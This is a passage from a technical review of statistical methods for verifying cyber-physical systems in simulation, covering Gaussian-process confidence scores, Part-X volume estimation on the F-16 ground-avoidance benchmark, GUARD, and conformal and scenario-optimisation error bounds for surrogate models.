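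With a stronger model and a budget of only 100 runs, LLM-Falsifier came first or tied for first against the tools of the 2025 competition on 14 of 21 requirements. It found violations of six requirements on the first run every time, but never found violations of four others, including two about gear changes. Gears change in whole steps, so the robustness stays constant over large areas and doesn't show the search which inputs are closer to a violation. FReaK violated one of the two gear-change requirements in about nine runs.

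### Calculating the score

Silvetti and colleagues had used a Gaussian process to steer a search, with the search ending at a set number of violations or iterations. Zhang and Arcaini fit one after the search has failed, and it doesn't matter which algorithm made the runs. The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to all the inputs tried and their robustness values, with a squared-exponential kernel. Choose its length scale and its overall size by maximum likelihood, which means taking the values that make the observed results most probable.
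2. Draw many random points in the parameter space and calculate μ − 1.96σ at each, the lower end of the model's 95% interval. Keep the few points with the lowest values and run a local search from each to find points that are lower still.
3. Take the joint normal distribution that the model gives for the robustness at these final points, and calculate the probability that all the values are positive. This is the score.

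The second step only selects points. It doesn't decide anything, unlike the ship algorithm's pointwise limit of three standard deviations.

An exact calculation would need the probability that the modelled function is positive at every point of a continuous space, which involves infinitely many correlated values. Mathematicians have no general formula for this, and most known results cover special cases such as Brownian motion, the path of a randomly jostled particle. Even for a few dozen points there is no simple formula, so Zhang and Arcaini use an existing numerical method.

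Because the score uses a few points in place of the whole space, it can be higher than the model's own probability that there is no violation but, apart from numerical error, never lower. A function that is positive everywhere is also positive at the chosen points, but the reverse may not be true.

In the ferry example, with runs at 2, 4 and 6 m/s and a length scale of 1 m/s, the 95% bound is lowest at about 4.8 m/s, where the chance of a violation is 0.7%. The bound has a second, shallower dip near 3.3 m/s, where the chance is 0.1%. The probability that the robustness is positive is 99.2% at both speeds together and about 99.1% over the whole range, so these two speeds are nearly enough to estimate the probability for the whole range.

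However, the algorithm might find only one of the two dips. The lowest fifth of the bounds all come from speeds between about 4.4 and 5.2 m/s. If the algorithm keeps fewer than a fifth of its random points, every local search starts in that range and ends at 4.8 m/s. Missing one shallow dip hardly changes the score, but a space with more parameters can have many shallow dips. If there were fifty independent dips besides the deepest one, each with a 0.1% probability of containing a violation, the probability of no violation anywhere would be 94.5%, but a calculation that used only the deepest dip would still give 99.3%.

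The length scale has a much larger effect. The same three runs and two dips give a score of about 90% with 0.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s, and practically 100% with 2 m/s.

### Does the score behave sensibly?

Zhang and Arcaini tried the score on seven requirements for three simulation models: four for an automatic transmission, two for a free-floating robot and one for Toyota's engine controller. Their labels for the requirements differ from the competition's. They first kept adding random runs and recalculated the score as they went. They hoped it would never fall, because a score that only rises wouldn't give high confidence too early.

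The score mostly rose for five requirements, with some early fluctuation. For the other two, it stayed high for a while and then settled at a lower value. The score for AT4, which concerns engine speed, fell when new runs came much closer to a violation than any before. For AFC1, the requirement for the Toyota controller, the lowest robustness was small from the start, but the model needed more data to learn this. In both cases, a tester who had stopped at the first high score would have reported more confidence than the later runs supported.

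If run 300 barely passes, the confidence score should fall, because the system comes closer to failing than earlier runs suggested. Testers should be more wary of high scores early in the search, when the model has estimated its length scale from very few runs.

The second experiment asked whether the score is lower when a system passes by less. Zhang and Arcaini made five versions of each requirement, some stricter than others, and ran up to 2,000 random simulations on each. Versions with a smaller lowest robustness did generally get lower scores, which they call soundness. The size of the effect varied a great deal:

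| Requirement | Difference in lowest robustness between versions | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| AT2 (transmission) | 21.3% | 89 points |
| FFR1 (robot) | 2.04% | 9 points |
| AT3 (transmission) | 0.99% | 15 points |
| AT4 (transmission) | 0.36% | 35 points |

Zhang and Arcaini regard the last three differences as modest. But for AT4, a change of about a third of a percent in the lowest robustness accompanied a 35-point change in the score, which is a lot for a number that might go in a safety case. Part of the change in the score may come from differences between the random samples.

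### Why a better searcher can earn a lower score

The third experiment compared three search methods on three of the requirements, with 2,000 runs per search and ten repetitions. Random search usually scored highest. CMA-ES, a greedy optimiser that concentrates its runs around the best results so far, got low scores that varied the most between repetitions. Monte Carlo tree search, which splits its effort between promising and unexplored regions, was the most consistent. It scored well when it explored enough, but it was too greedy on AT3.

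The reason is that the Gaussian process's variance depends on where the runs are. Suppose a greedy search on the ferry finds its lowest robustness near 4 m/s and makes its next fifty runs there. The model's uncertainty is then very small near 4 m/s but still large near 2 and 6 m/s, so the 95% bound is low at those two speeds, which lowers the score. Fifty runs spread over the whole range would not have left those speeds so uncertain.

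Researchers knew of this conflict before anyone calculated a score. *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification* (2017) points out that covering the space takes many runs on correct behaviour, while finding violations requires concentrating on behaviour that is nearly incorrect. Some coverage also helps find violations, because a greedy search can get stuck around a local minimum that isn't a violation. *Two Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) adds that if the search finds no violations, coverage gives some confidence that none exist.

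But the score doesn't account for how good the search tool is. If a tool usually finds violations where they exist, a failed search is evidence that there are none, wherever the tool made its runs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested LLM-Falsifier on 21 requirements, all of which other tools had violated, and it found a violation in 156 of 210 attempts (74%). As a rough estimate, a tester who gives even odds that a new system has a violation should raise the probability of no violation from 50% to about 80% after a failed search with this tool.

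Repeating the search adds little, because the tool's failures depend much more on the type of requirement than on chance. The tool succeeded in all ten attempts on 15 of the 21 requirements and in none on four. If each attempt independently had a 26% chance of missing a violation, ten failures in a row would be practically conclusive. Because they happened on 19% of the requirements, they raise the tester's probability that no violation exists only to about 84%. A search with a different kind of tool would probably add more than the second to tenth repetitions. All these figures assume that the new system resembles the benchmarks, which is hard to defend for a complete ship or car.

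Random search, by contrast, covers the space well, so the Gaussian process gives it high scores. Yet it missed the violation in the five-car model 15,000 times.

### Can the score end a campaign?

Zhang and Arcaini suggest that the score could serve as a stopping rule and leave this to future work. The score would then need a definite meaning, for example that about 95% of systems with a score of 95% have no violation. Statisticians call such a probability calibrated. The experiments tested whether the score rises with more data and whether it ranks stricter and looser requirements correctly, but a score can pass both tests and still be far too high.

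There are reasons to expect that it often is. It uses only a few points and treats the estimated length scale as exact. The method also assumes that similar inputs give similar robustness, and Zhang and Arcaini acknowledge that this may not hold for systems that switch between discrete modes. Four of their seven requirements concern such a system, a car that changes gear.

The number of parameters is also a problem. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use ten for the throttle and brake. An even grid of 2,000 runs over ten parameters would have only about two values per parameter, so a score near 100% would have to come mostly from the assumption of smoothness.

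The competition's models would make a good test of calibration. A researcher could run many random searches on the five-car requirement, keep the failed ones and calculate their scores. Since a violation exists, high scores would show that the method can be badly wrong. The researcher would also need systems known to have no violation, such as simple models with a mathematical proof, to check that the score isn't low for everything.

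Until somebody does this, a high score is a poor reason to accept a system. A low score is more useful, because it means the search has left large gaps or come close to a violation, and the points with the lowest bounds are good places for the next runs. Calculating the score takes up to 30 seconds, which is short if each simulation takes minutes.

Zhang and Arcaini later worked on a second measure that is closer to this use. In *A Robustness-Based Confidence Measure for Hybrid System Falsification*, Takisaka, Zhang and colleagues (2023) base confidence on how much of the input space the search has explored and how thoroughly it has examined the areas with low robustness. Both kinds of effort count towards the score, whereas the earlier score tended to favour random search. They present the measure as a help in deciding whether to give a search more budget, and report that it can distinguish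 between different requirements on common benchmarks.

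## The F-16 benchmark: estimating how much of the parameter space violates the requirement

The ship algorithm and ordinary falsification both stop at the first violation, but a developer often needs to know how much of the parameter space violates the requirement. If all the violations lie in one region, the developer can look for the fault there or forbid operation under those conditions. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya et al., 2021) describes an algorithm that continues after finding a violation. It divides the parameter space into boxes that satisfy the requirement, violate it or remain undecided, and estimates the volume of the violating part. It can also build this map from runs that another search tool has already made, so a tester could apply it after a failed search.

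### One round of Part-X

Part-X assumes that the simulator is deterministic. It starts with a single undecided box, the whole parameter space, and repeats these steps:

1. Bring each undecided box up to a minimum number of runs (10 or 30 in the experiments), placed by Latin hypercube sampling, and fit a separate Gaussian process to each box.
2. Add ten runs to each of these boxes, one at a time, where the *expected improvement* is highest.
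3. Label each box satisfying, violating or undecided.
4. Share 100 more runs among the boxes that already have a label, and make a box undecided again if it no longer meets the condition for its label.
5. Split every undecided box in two, across a randomly chosen parameter.

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a new run would beat the lowest robustness found so far in the box, counting zero if it doesn't beat it. If that lowest value is *f*\*, and the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then

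$$EI = (f^* - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{f^*-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. For the ferry's three runs and a length scale of 1 m/s, the lowest robustness so far is 35 m. The expected improvement is 3.1 m at a speed of 5 m/s and 0.9 m at 3 m/s, so the next run is at about 5 m/s.

The algorithm labels a box without running new simulations. It calculates μ − 1.96σ at several hundred random points in the box and keeps the lowest value, then repeats this 10 or 20 times and averages the results. If the average is above zero, with a small allowance for random variation, the algorithm labels the box satisfying. If the highest value of μ + 1.96σ, found in the same way, is below zero, it labels the box violating.

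This test is looser than the ship algorithm's three-standard-deviation test, and both check each point separately. If we ignore the minimum number of runs, the ferry's whole speed range would count as satisfying the requirement after three runs under this test, while the ship algorithm would need a fourth.

The rechecking in step 4 also has a weakness. Part-X divides those 100 runs in proportion to each model's average probability of a violation, so most go to boxes already labelled violating, and a box wrongly labelled satisfying with high confidence gets almost none.

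### How the campaign ends

Pedrielli and colleagues give three possible endings. Every box may have a label, the remaining undecided boxes may be too small to split, or the budget may run out. (Their pseudocode checks only the budget and keeps rechecking labelled boxes until it is spent.)

A campaign that finds violations will usually end because the budget runs out. Part-X can't correctly give either label to a box that straddles the boundary between passing and failing scenarios, so it has to keep splitting the box. In the experiments, the smallest permitted box was 0.1% of each parameter's range, which takes ten halvings of each range. With two parameters, a boundary that runs from one side of the space to the other crosses about a thousand of these boxes, and with three parameters it crosses about a million. Each box would need at least ten runs, but the budget was 5,000 runs in total.

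The tester can then estimate the violating volume in two ways. The first is to add the undecided boxes to the violating ones, which gives a pessimistic estimate. The second is to use the Gaussian processes to predict the outcome at each point, including points inside undecided boxes.

### Separate models for separate boxes

Suppose that at 4.65 m/s the ferry switches from passing behind slower vessels to passing ahead of faster ones, and its robustness drops from 60 m to 20 m. To fit this drop, a single Gaussian process would need a short length scale, and therefore closely spaced runs, over the whole range.

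After Part-X has split the range twice, the boxes from 2 to 4 m/s and from 5 to 6 m/s contain no jump, so their models can learn long length scales and need few runs. Only the box around 4.65 m/s is still difficult, and each further split halves its width.

Local models don't help find a narrow failure region that no run has hit. If the ferry fails only between 4.6 and 4.7 m/s, ten Latin hypercube runs have a 25% chance of sampling a speed in that window. If they miss it, expected improvement directs the next runs to wherever the model predicts low robustness, which may be elsewhere.

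### The bound on misclassified volume

In the journal version of *Part-X* (2023), Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues advise practitioners to adjust the number of tests until they reach the confidence they want. This requires a guarantee that remains valid when they check the results repeatedly. The 2021 paper gives a bound on the misclassified volume that is meant to hold in every round.

The tester sets a tolerance for how much of the space may carry the wrong label. For a labelled box with *n* runs, the proof gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that the mislabelled part stays within the tolerance, where

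$$\delta = \frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\alpha) + 2\ln n + 1}{n}$$

The tester chooses the significance level α, which halves with every split, and *p* is the probability of a violation according to the box's model. The proof covers the whole map by multiplying these probabilities over all boxes and rounds.

The product shrinks quickly as the map gets finer. Even with the most favourable *p* and α fixed at 5%, spreading 5,000 runs evenly over 10 boxes gives a guarantee of only 72%, and spreading them over 50 boxes gives one of less than 0.1%.

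The proof also makes strong assumptions about the fitted models. It assumes that the length scales and variances are known, although Part-X has to estimate them from the runs. It also assumes that each model passes cross-validation (predicts left-out runs well) and that the boxes are independent. The formula is based on David McAllester's theorem for independent random samples, but expected improvement chooses each run using the results of earlier ones.

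A more basic problem in the 2021 proof is that the tolerance doesn't appear in δ, so a tester who tolerates an error of 10% of the volume gets the same guarantee as one who tolerates a billionth. McAllester's theorem limits the share of a box that is mislabelled, but the proof treats that limit as the probability of exceeding the tolerance. Without a better argument for this step, the map is an estimate with no dependable confidence level.

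### Results on three test functions

Pedrielli and colleagues first tried Part-X on three standard mathematical functions of two variables, with a budget of 5,000 evaluations and 50 repetitions. For comparison, they evaluated each function at 150,000 random points. As shares of the total area, their estimates of the region below zero were:

| Function | Violating and undecided boxes | Gaussian process prediction | Random points |
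|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 47.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Goldstein–Price | 29.4% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Himmelblau | 32.0% | 17.7% | 17.0% |

The box totals are much too high because so many boxes straddle the boundary. The Gaussian process predictions are far better, since Part-X concentrates its runs near the boundary.

For Himmelblau's function, whose violating region has several separate parts, the difference between the two estimates is small but more than six times the standard error of the random estimate. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and one of the estimates is probably biased. The Part-X repetitions agreed almost perfectly, and the method gave the same estimate whether Pedrielli and colleagues used the model's median or its 99% quantile, but neither check would have revealed a bias in Part-X.

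### Results for the F-16

The F-16 benchmark, which also appears in the ARCH competition, simulates a simplified system that takes control of a fighter aircraft to keep it from hitting the ground. The parameters are the aircraft's initial roll (36 to 51 degrees), pitch (90 to 97 degrees below the horizontal, diving almost straight down) and yaw (45 to 67.5 degrees). The requirement is that the altitude stays above zero for 15 seconds, so the robustness is the lowest altitude in the run.

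Pedrielli and colleagues repeated the campaign 50 times at each of several starting altitudes, with 5,000 runs per campaign. They report volumes in cubic radians, converted here to shares of the parameter space:

| Starting altitude (ft) | Part-X campaigns that found a violation | Random campaigns that found one | Share according to Part-X | Share according to random runs | Lowest altitude Part-X found (ft) |
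|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 5.3% | 5.3% | −38.5 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 0.038% | 0.018% | −0.45 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 0.032% | 0.006% | −0.25 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 0.026% | 0 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.024% | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.00003% | 0 | 11.6 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 |

Part-X is clearly more efficient than random sampling at 2,300 ft. About 95% of its campaigns gave an estimate between 5.2% and 5.4% for the share of the parameter space that violates the requirement. A random campaign would need about 140,000 runs to be that consistent.

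Its lead in finding rare violations is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Pedrielli and colleagues report 250,000 random runs in total, or 5,000 per campaign, but their averages and spreads fit campaigns of only 2,000 runs. At 2,338.2 ft, for example, the figures match six campaigns that each found exactly one violation in 2,000 runs. With 5,000 runs each, about 30 of the 50 random campaigns would have found a violation at 2,338 ft, and about 13 at 2,338.2 ft.

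Near the limit, Part-X overestimates the violating share. Each extra foot of starting altitude raises the lowest point of the flight by almost exactly a foot, so the worst scenario found stops being a violation at about 2,338.45 ft. Part-X's estimate hardly changes there. At 2,338.5 ft, 100,000 random runs produced no violations, which gives 95% confidence that the share is below 0.003%, about an eighth of Part-X's estimate. Overestimating is the safer error, and some caution is reasonable when the aircraft clears the ground by less than an inch in the worst scenario found.

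Pedrielli and colleagues call the result at 2,350 ft inconclusive because the interval around the estimate includes zero. They let the engineer choose between accepting the small remaining volume and resuming sampling in the most doubtful boxes. But the interval also includes zero at 2,338 ft, where 35 campaigns found actual violations. A single confirmed failing run shows that a violation exists, but the interval can't settle the question because it describes how much the estimates vary between campaigns.

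### A share of the volume is not a probability of failure

The ferry in the first section fails between 4.6 and 4.7 m/s, which gave a violation probability of 0.1% on one route and 30% on another. On both routes, that interval is 2.5% of the range from 2 to 6 m/s.

The share also depends on how the tester describes the scenarios. If the other vessel's speed ranged from 0 to 10 m/s, the share would fall to 1%, although the ferry would be no safer. If the tester used the vessel's time to travel 100 m instead of its speed, the same window would fill 1.4% of the space. The F-16's 5.3% is a share of a space containing only near-vertical dives, which pilots seldom fly at 2,300 ft.

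Pedrielli and colleagues suggest interpreting the volume as the probability that a failing input exists. For this ferry, that probability is 100%, because the window contains failing inputs. To get the probability of a violation in use, the tester has to weight the map by the operating distribution.

### Maps that show where to doubt them

Part-X leaves doubtful regions undecided. In *Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017) instead predict an outcome for every scenario and attach a confidence to each prediction. They fit one Gaussian process to the whole space, predict a pass wherever its mean is positive, and use its mean and variance to calculate the probability of passing. The algorithm places new runs mainly where that probability is close to 50%. It chooses them in batches and penalizes similar scenarios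 within each batch.

One test used an F-16 autopilot that must keep the aircraft within 35 feet of its initial altitude while turning. The four parameters were three initial angles and the aircraft's inertia. After 500 runs, the model predicted the wrong outcome for fewer than 3% of 937,692 grid points on average, which was 37% fewer errors than with the next best method of choosing runs. The error rate was considerably lower among predictions with more than 95% confidence, so the confidence levels helped identify which predictions were more likely to be wrong.

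Even 3% of that grid is about 28,000 scenarios. That 3% includes both false alarms and missed failures, though missed failures matter far more for safety. In another of the team's examples, the error could rise with more runs if the kernel's settings were kept fixed.

*Closed-Loop Statistical Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Subject to Parametric Uncertainties* (2017), by the same team, adds random disturbances such as wind turbulence, so the model predicts how often each scenario would pass. It assumes that robustness is normally distributed, with the same variance in every scenario. In one example, after the 10% of scenarios with the least certain predictions were removed, the average error of the remaining predictions was 40% lower.

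### GUARD: pass, fail or unknown

*Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to self-driving vehicles. Its method, GUARD, labels a scenario "pass" if the Gaussian process predicts a probability of passing at or above a chosen threshold, "fail" if the predicted probability of failing meets the same threshold, and "unknown" otherwise. Raising the threshold makes the labels more reliable but leaves more of the space unknown.

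GUARD uses its first 200 runs to reduce uncertainty and then favours scenarios near the predicted boundary. Tu and colleagues tested it on ten driving situations, such as another vehicle cutting in, with five parameters each and 1,000 runs. A run failed if the vehicle came within 1 m of another. With a threshold of 70%, GUARD compared with a coarse grid as follows:

| | GUARD | Grid |
|---|---|---|
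| Share of the space with a label | 94% | 88% |
| Share of failing scenarios found | 59% | 25% |
| Share of "pass" labels that were wrong | 5.9% | 18.9% |

GUARD's map is much better, but about one in 17 scenarios labelled "pass" actually failed. This threshold may suit a developer looking for faults, but it is too low for accepting a vehicle.

Tu and colleagues also used the method to compare two versions of a driving program. The more aggressive version failed in 24.0% of the parameter space, compared with 18.5% for the original. By overlaying the maps, they found scenarios that only the aggressive version failed, including a collision during a lane change beside merging traffic. An error in the map does little harm here because the developer can run the scenario to check.

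The number of runs affects where such a boundary appears. In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) mapped collisions for a car approaching a traffic jam, varying two speeds and the radar's viewing angle. The boundaries from two sets of 100 runs differed by up to 4.5 units (in a mixture of km/h and degrees). With 1,000 runs in each set, the largest difference was 1.25.

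### Using the map to choose runs, not to give the verdict

Two recent methods use the Gaussian process as a guide and base the final claim on another calculation. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), a Gaussian process fitted to 1,000 simulated runs helps decide which boxes of starting points to split and which to check first. A separate program then tries to prove the requirement for every point in a box. A wrong prediction can waste computing time but can't lead to a false certificate.

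*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses only simulations. The method first uses a Gaussian process to outline the region where failures seem likely. It then makes new random runs, some from this region and some from a stated operating distribution, and weights each result to correct for the extra runs in the risky region. This gives an upper bound on the violation probability. If the Gaussian process outlines the region poorly, the bound is looser but still valid.

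The tests of the method used a quadrotor and a car that has to brake behind another. A simplified calculation for the car had assumed braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car could brake at only 3 m/s², so some starting conditions that looked safe led to collisions. As the number of runs *N* grew, the gap between the bound and the true probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, compared with roughly 1/√*N* for ordinary random runs.

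The weighted method's faster convergence gives a tighter bound only in long campaigns. Suppose the violation probability is 0.1%, the map is perfect and half the runs come from the risky region. The weighted method's formula gives a typical 95% bound of 0.27% after 10,000 runs, while 10,000 ordinary random runs give 0.17%. The two bounds become equal at about 100,000 runs. If no run fails, the weighted method needs about 1,720 runs to support a violation probability below 1%, compared with 299 for the fixed-length test.

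## Surrogate models with error bounds checked on fresh simulations

The Gaussian process bounds in the ship and F-16 campaigns are only as reliable as their prior assumptions. A tester can avoid this dependence by measuring the surrogate's error on simulations that were not used to fit it. The resulting error bound holds even if the surrogate is very inaccurate, although the bound will be very wide.

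### A 95% bound from 99 spare runs

Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, use a method called split conformal prediction. The tester draws scenarios at random from the operating distribution, simulates them, and fits any kind of surrogate to half of them. The other half are the calibration runs. For each one, the tester records the error, which is the difference between the predicted and the simulated robustness, ignoring the sign. With *n* calibration runs and a permitted miss rate α, the error bound *d* is the *k*th smallest error, where

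$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 calibration runs and α = 5%, *k* is 95. If the ferry's 95th smallest error is 12 m and the surrogate predicts a robustness of 40 m for a new encounter, the interval is 28 to 52 m. Such intervals contain the true value 95% of the time.

The reason is that if the new encounter were simulated too, its error would come from the same distribution as the 99 others, and the surrogate was fitted to none of these runs. The new error is therefore equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. Ignoring ties, it has a 95% probability of ranking among the lowest 95, which would put it within the bound. This holds for any ferry, any surrogate and any shape of the error distribution.

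Even a surrogate that predicts 50 m for every encounter gets a valid error bound. If its 95th smallest error is 60 m, the interval is always −10 to 110 m, which contains the true value 95% of the time but is too wide to support a verdict.

A 95% bound requires at least 19 calibration runs, because with only 18 the formula would use the 19th smallest error, which does not exist.

### Splitting the parameter space

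Fan and colleagues judge a whole region by finding the surrogate's lowest and highest predictions there and widening that range by *d* on both sides. They label the region safe if the whole range is above zero and unsafe if it is all below zero. Otherwise, they split the region and run new random simulations in each part. Their most efficient version splits the region at the point where a Gaussian process is most uncertain, which gives four smaller boxes with two parameters and would give 1,024 with ten.

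The campaign ends when every box has a label or is narrower than a preset fraction of the full range. In the experiments, a box that reached the minimum size counted as unsafe if it contained a violation and as unknown otherwise.

The surrogate was a Gaussian process, but the kernel they chose makes it little more than a straight-line fit to each box. With 100 runs per box and a 95% level, the method divided the parameter space as follows:

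| Case | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underpowered car climbing a hill | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Lane keeping, limit on heading error | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Lane keeping, time to settle in the lane | 77.2% | 22.0% | 0.8% |
| F-16, level flight | 67.2% | 32.8% | 0% |
| F-16, pull-up | 43.5% | 56.1% | 0.4% |
| F-16, avoiding the ground | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0% |

The hill-climbing car needed 364 boxes, compared with 457 when the boxes were halved along a random parameter. At 100 runs each, the 364 final boxes alone take 36,400 simulations, which is a lot for a problem with two parameters.

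Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the last map matches their reference simulations less well than the others. They attribute this to the irregular robustness surface and say the method errs on the side of safety. The rule for the smallest boxes probably contributed, since it labels a box unsafe after a single violation. The 96.1% is therefore not the share of scenarios that violate the requirement, and the 95% level doesn't apply to boxes labelled this way.

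They also tested an artificial pancreas with only ten runs per box, half of them for calibration. At the 95% level, the formula requires the sixth smallest of five errors, which does not exist. Five calibration runs can support a level of at most 83%. The claim that the method can give the required guarantee with any number of runs is therefore wrong unless the tester accepts an infinitely wide interval. For a patient who eats five meals a day, the method labelled the whole space safe at the 95% level, but the unsafe share was 6.6% in the reference simulations.

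### Why one percentage is not enough

A box labelled "safe" can still contain scenarios that violate the requirement. With 50 calibration runs, *d* is the 49th smallest error, so one run may have a larger error. Every prediction in a box labelled safe is above *d*, so a run can violate the requirement only if its error is larger than *d*. A box can therefore get the label even if one of the 50 runs violates the requirement. A box in which 5% of scenarios violate the requirement can be labelled safe up to 28% of the time, and one in which 10% do, up to 3.4% of the time.

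The 95% probability is an average over the calibration runs and the new scenario. It limits the chance that a box is labeled "safe" and the next scenario then violates the requirement, but it doesn't guarantee that 95% of scenarios pass in the boxes labeled safe. Fan and colleagues overlook this difference in their theorem about all the safe boxes together. Their algorithm also splits and retests every box that isn't labeled safe, which creates more chances for a box to be labeled safe by chance.

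O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, give the exact variation between calibration sets. If *r* of the *n* calibration errors are larger than the bound, the probability that more than a share ε of all scenarios exceed it is

$$\eta = \sum_{i=0}^{r} \binom{n}{i}\,\varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}$$

With 99 calibration runs and the bound set at the 95th smallest error, *r* is 4. On average, 5% of scenarios exceed the bound, as guaranteed, but the share is above 5% in 44% of calibration sets and above 9% in one in twenty.

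A more informative guarantee therefore has two numbers. The *error rate* ε is the share of scenarios that may break the bound, and the *significance level* η is the chance that more than this share break it because the calibration runs were unrepresentative. Computer scientists call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to η and "approximately" to ε. From the 99 ferry runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 9% of encounters have an error above 12 m. To lower the error rate to 5% at the same confidence, the tester has to use the second-largest error as the bound instead of the fifth-largest.

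### The largest error of a neural network

In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2022) state both numbers from the start. They train a small neural network to predict the shortest distance between a self-driving car and other road users, then look for the smallest λ such that the prediction is within λ of the simulated distance in every sampled run. This is a simple case of *scenario optimisation*, in which the tester solves an optimisation problem for a finite random sample of conditions and then bounds the share of all conditions for which the solution fails.

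Since λ is the only unknown, the solution is the largest error in the sample. Let *q* be the error size that exactly a share ε of all scenarios exceed. The largest of *K* errors falls below *q* only if all *K* runs come from the other 1 − ε of scenarios, which has probability (1 − ε)^K. Requiring this probability to be at most η gives the zero-failure formula from the emergency-braking test, with "the error exceeds λ" in place of "the car violates the requirement". For an error rate of 1% and 99.9% confidence, *K* is 688. Li and colleagues use a looser formula, meant for problems with several unknowns, which requires 1,582 runs.

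The network's formula is known and consists of linear pieces, so existing software can then verify whether the predicted distance minus λ is at least 0.1 m for every combination of parameters. If it is, the car keeps that distance in at least 99% of scenarios, with 99.9% confidence.

The car ran LAV, a driving program that then ranked third on the leaderboard of the CARLA simulator. Its tests covered five traffic situations at two locations each, with eight weather parameters besides speeds and distances. Three of the ten cases passed:

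| Situation | λ at the two locations (m) | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Car in front brakes hard | 6.87 and 5.42 | Second only |
| Following a pedestrian | 0.71 and 4.22 | Both |
| Another car runs a red light | 4.69 and 2.99 | Neither |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crosses | 2.67 and 2.89 | Neither |
| Another car cuts in | 0.40 and 0.88 | Neither |

A failed verification doesn't mean the car is dangerous. In the first braking case, the network's counterexample was a scenario with a predicted distance of 5.5 m, which would be safe. Verification failed only because λ was 6.9 m, which is larger than the predicted distance. In the other six failed cases, the predicted distance was below 0.1 m, and a tester would have to simulate those scenarios to see whether the car comes that close.

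Unusually large errors also revealed that LAV sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for no reason, once in 3,000 runs when following a pedestrian and 26 times in the red-light situation. After Li and colleagues discarded these runs and retrained the network, λ for following a pedestrian fell from 13.4 m to 0.7 m.

Finding the fault was useful, but discarding the affected runs limits the claim to journeys on which the fault doesn't occur. The 26 stops make up 0.87% of the red-light runs, almost the whole permitted error rate. O'Sullivan and colleagues' formula gives the number of runs needed when some are discarded properly. If the tester decides in advance to ignore the largest error, a 1% permitted error rate and 99.9% confidence require 920 runs instead of 688.

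### What the surrogate adds to the verdict

When Li and colleagues' method declares a case safe, every prediction minus λ is at least 0.1 m, and no simulated distance in the sampled runs is more than λ below its prediction. The simulated distance is therefore at least 0.1 m in every sampled run. If those runs are at least 688 independent random draws, the zero-failure formula supports the same verdict without a neural network.

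The surrogate can therefore never verify a car that the plain count would reject, but it can reject one that the count would accept. This makes it hard to justify as a way to reach a verdict. It is useful because it predicts a distance, with an error bound, for scenarios nobody has run.

For the failed cases, Li and colleagues divide the ranges of two parameters into 400 cells and map the network's lowest prediction in each. The maps show, for instance, that when another car cuts in, LAV copes better if that car is fast and starts far away. The researchers don't subtract λ from these predictions, so a "safe" cell is one where the network predicts no violation, which is weaker than the verdict for a whole case.

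Later work combines the two studies' ideas. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) puts conformal error bounds on a learned model of the system at each time step, then applies neural-network verification software to the result. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) applies principal component analysis, which reduces many correlated quantities to a few, to the errors and reports tighter bounds in three systems with many variables.

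### Choosing the numbers before looking

A tester must fix the permitted error rate before seeing the calibration errors. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to try a 95% interval, find that it includes zero, and settle for 93%. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares this to p-hacking, which means adjusting a statistical analysis until it gives the desired result.

This mistake has occurred in published work. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) point out in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* that a study by Lin and Bansal counted the violations in a sample and then used that count to set the error rate for the same sample. O'Sullivan and colleagues object to the same study for a similar reason.

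Dietrich and colleagues show that a tester can correct for this by dividing η among all the counts that could have occurred. They compare the corrected bound with the holdout method, in which the tester fixes the prediction first, counts how many fresh runs fall outside it, and converts the count into an upper limit. In their example, the prediction was a region that should contain the future state of a chaotic oscillator, and η was one in a billion. These were the average upper limits on the error rate over 50 trials:

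| Fresh runs | Holdout method | Corrected conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.26% | 2.80% |
| 15,000 | 0.73% | 0.84% |

The holdout method is simpler and somewhat tighter. Dietrich and colleagues recommend it when the tester wants a two-number guarantee for an existing prediction, and see conformal prediction as more useful for adjusting a poor one. Conformal prediction can need a lot of data. At the same η, keeping the coverage within half a percentage point of 95% takes 72,347 calibration runs, and keeping it within five points takes 1,047.

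Li and colleagues' training loop has a related problem with optional stopping, because it recalculates λ after each round of training and stops when λ is small enough. With at most ten rounds, the tester can correct for this by dividing the permitted 0.1% chance of error by ten, which raises the requirement from 688 fresh runs to 917.

### A good average can hide a bad region

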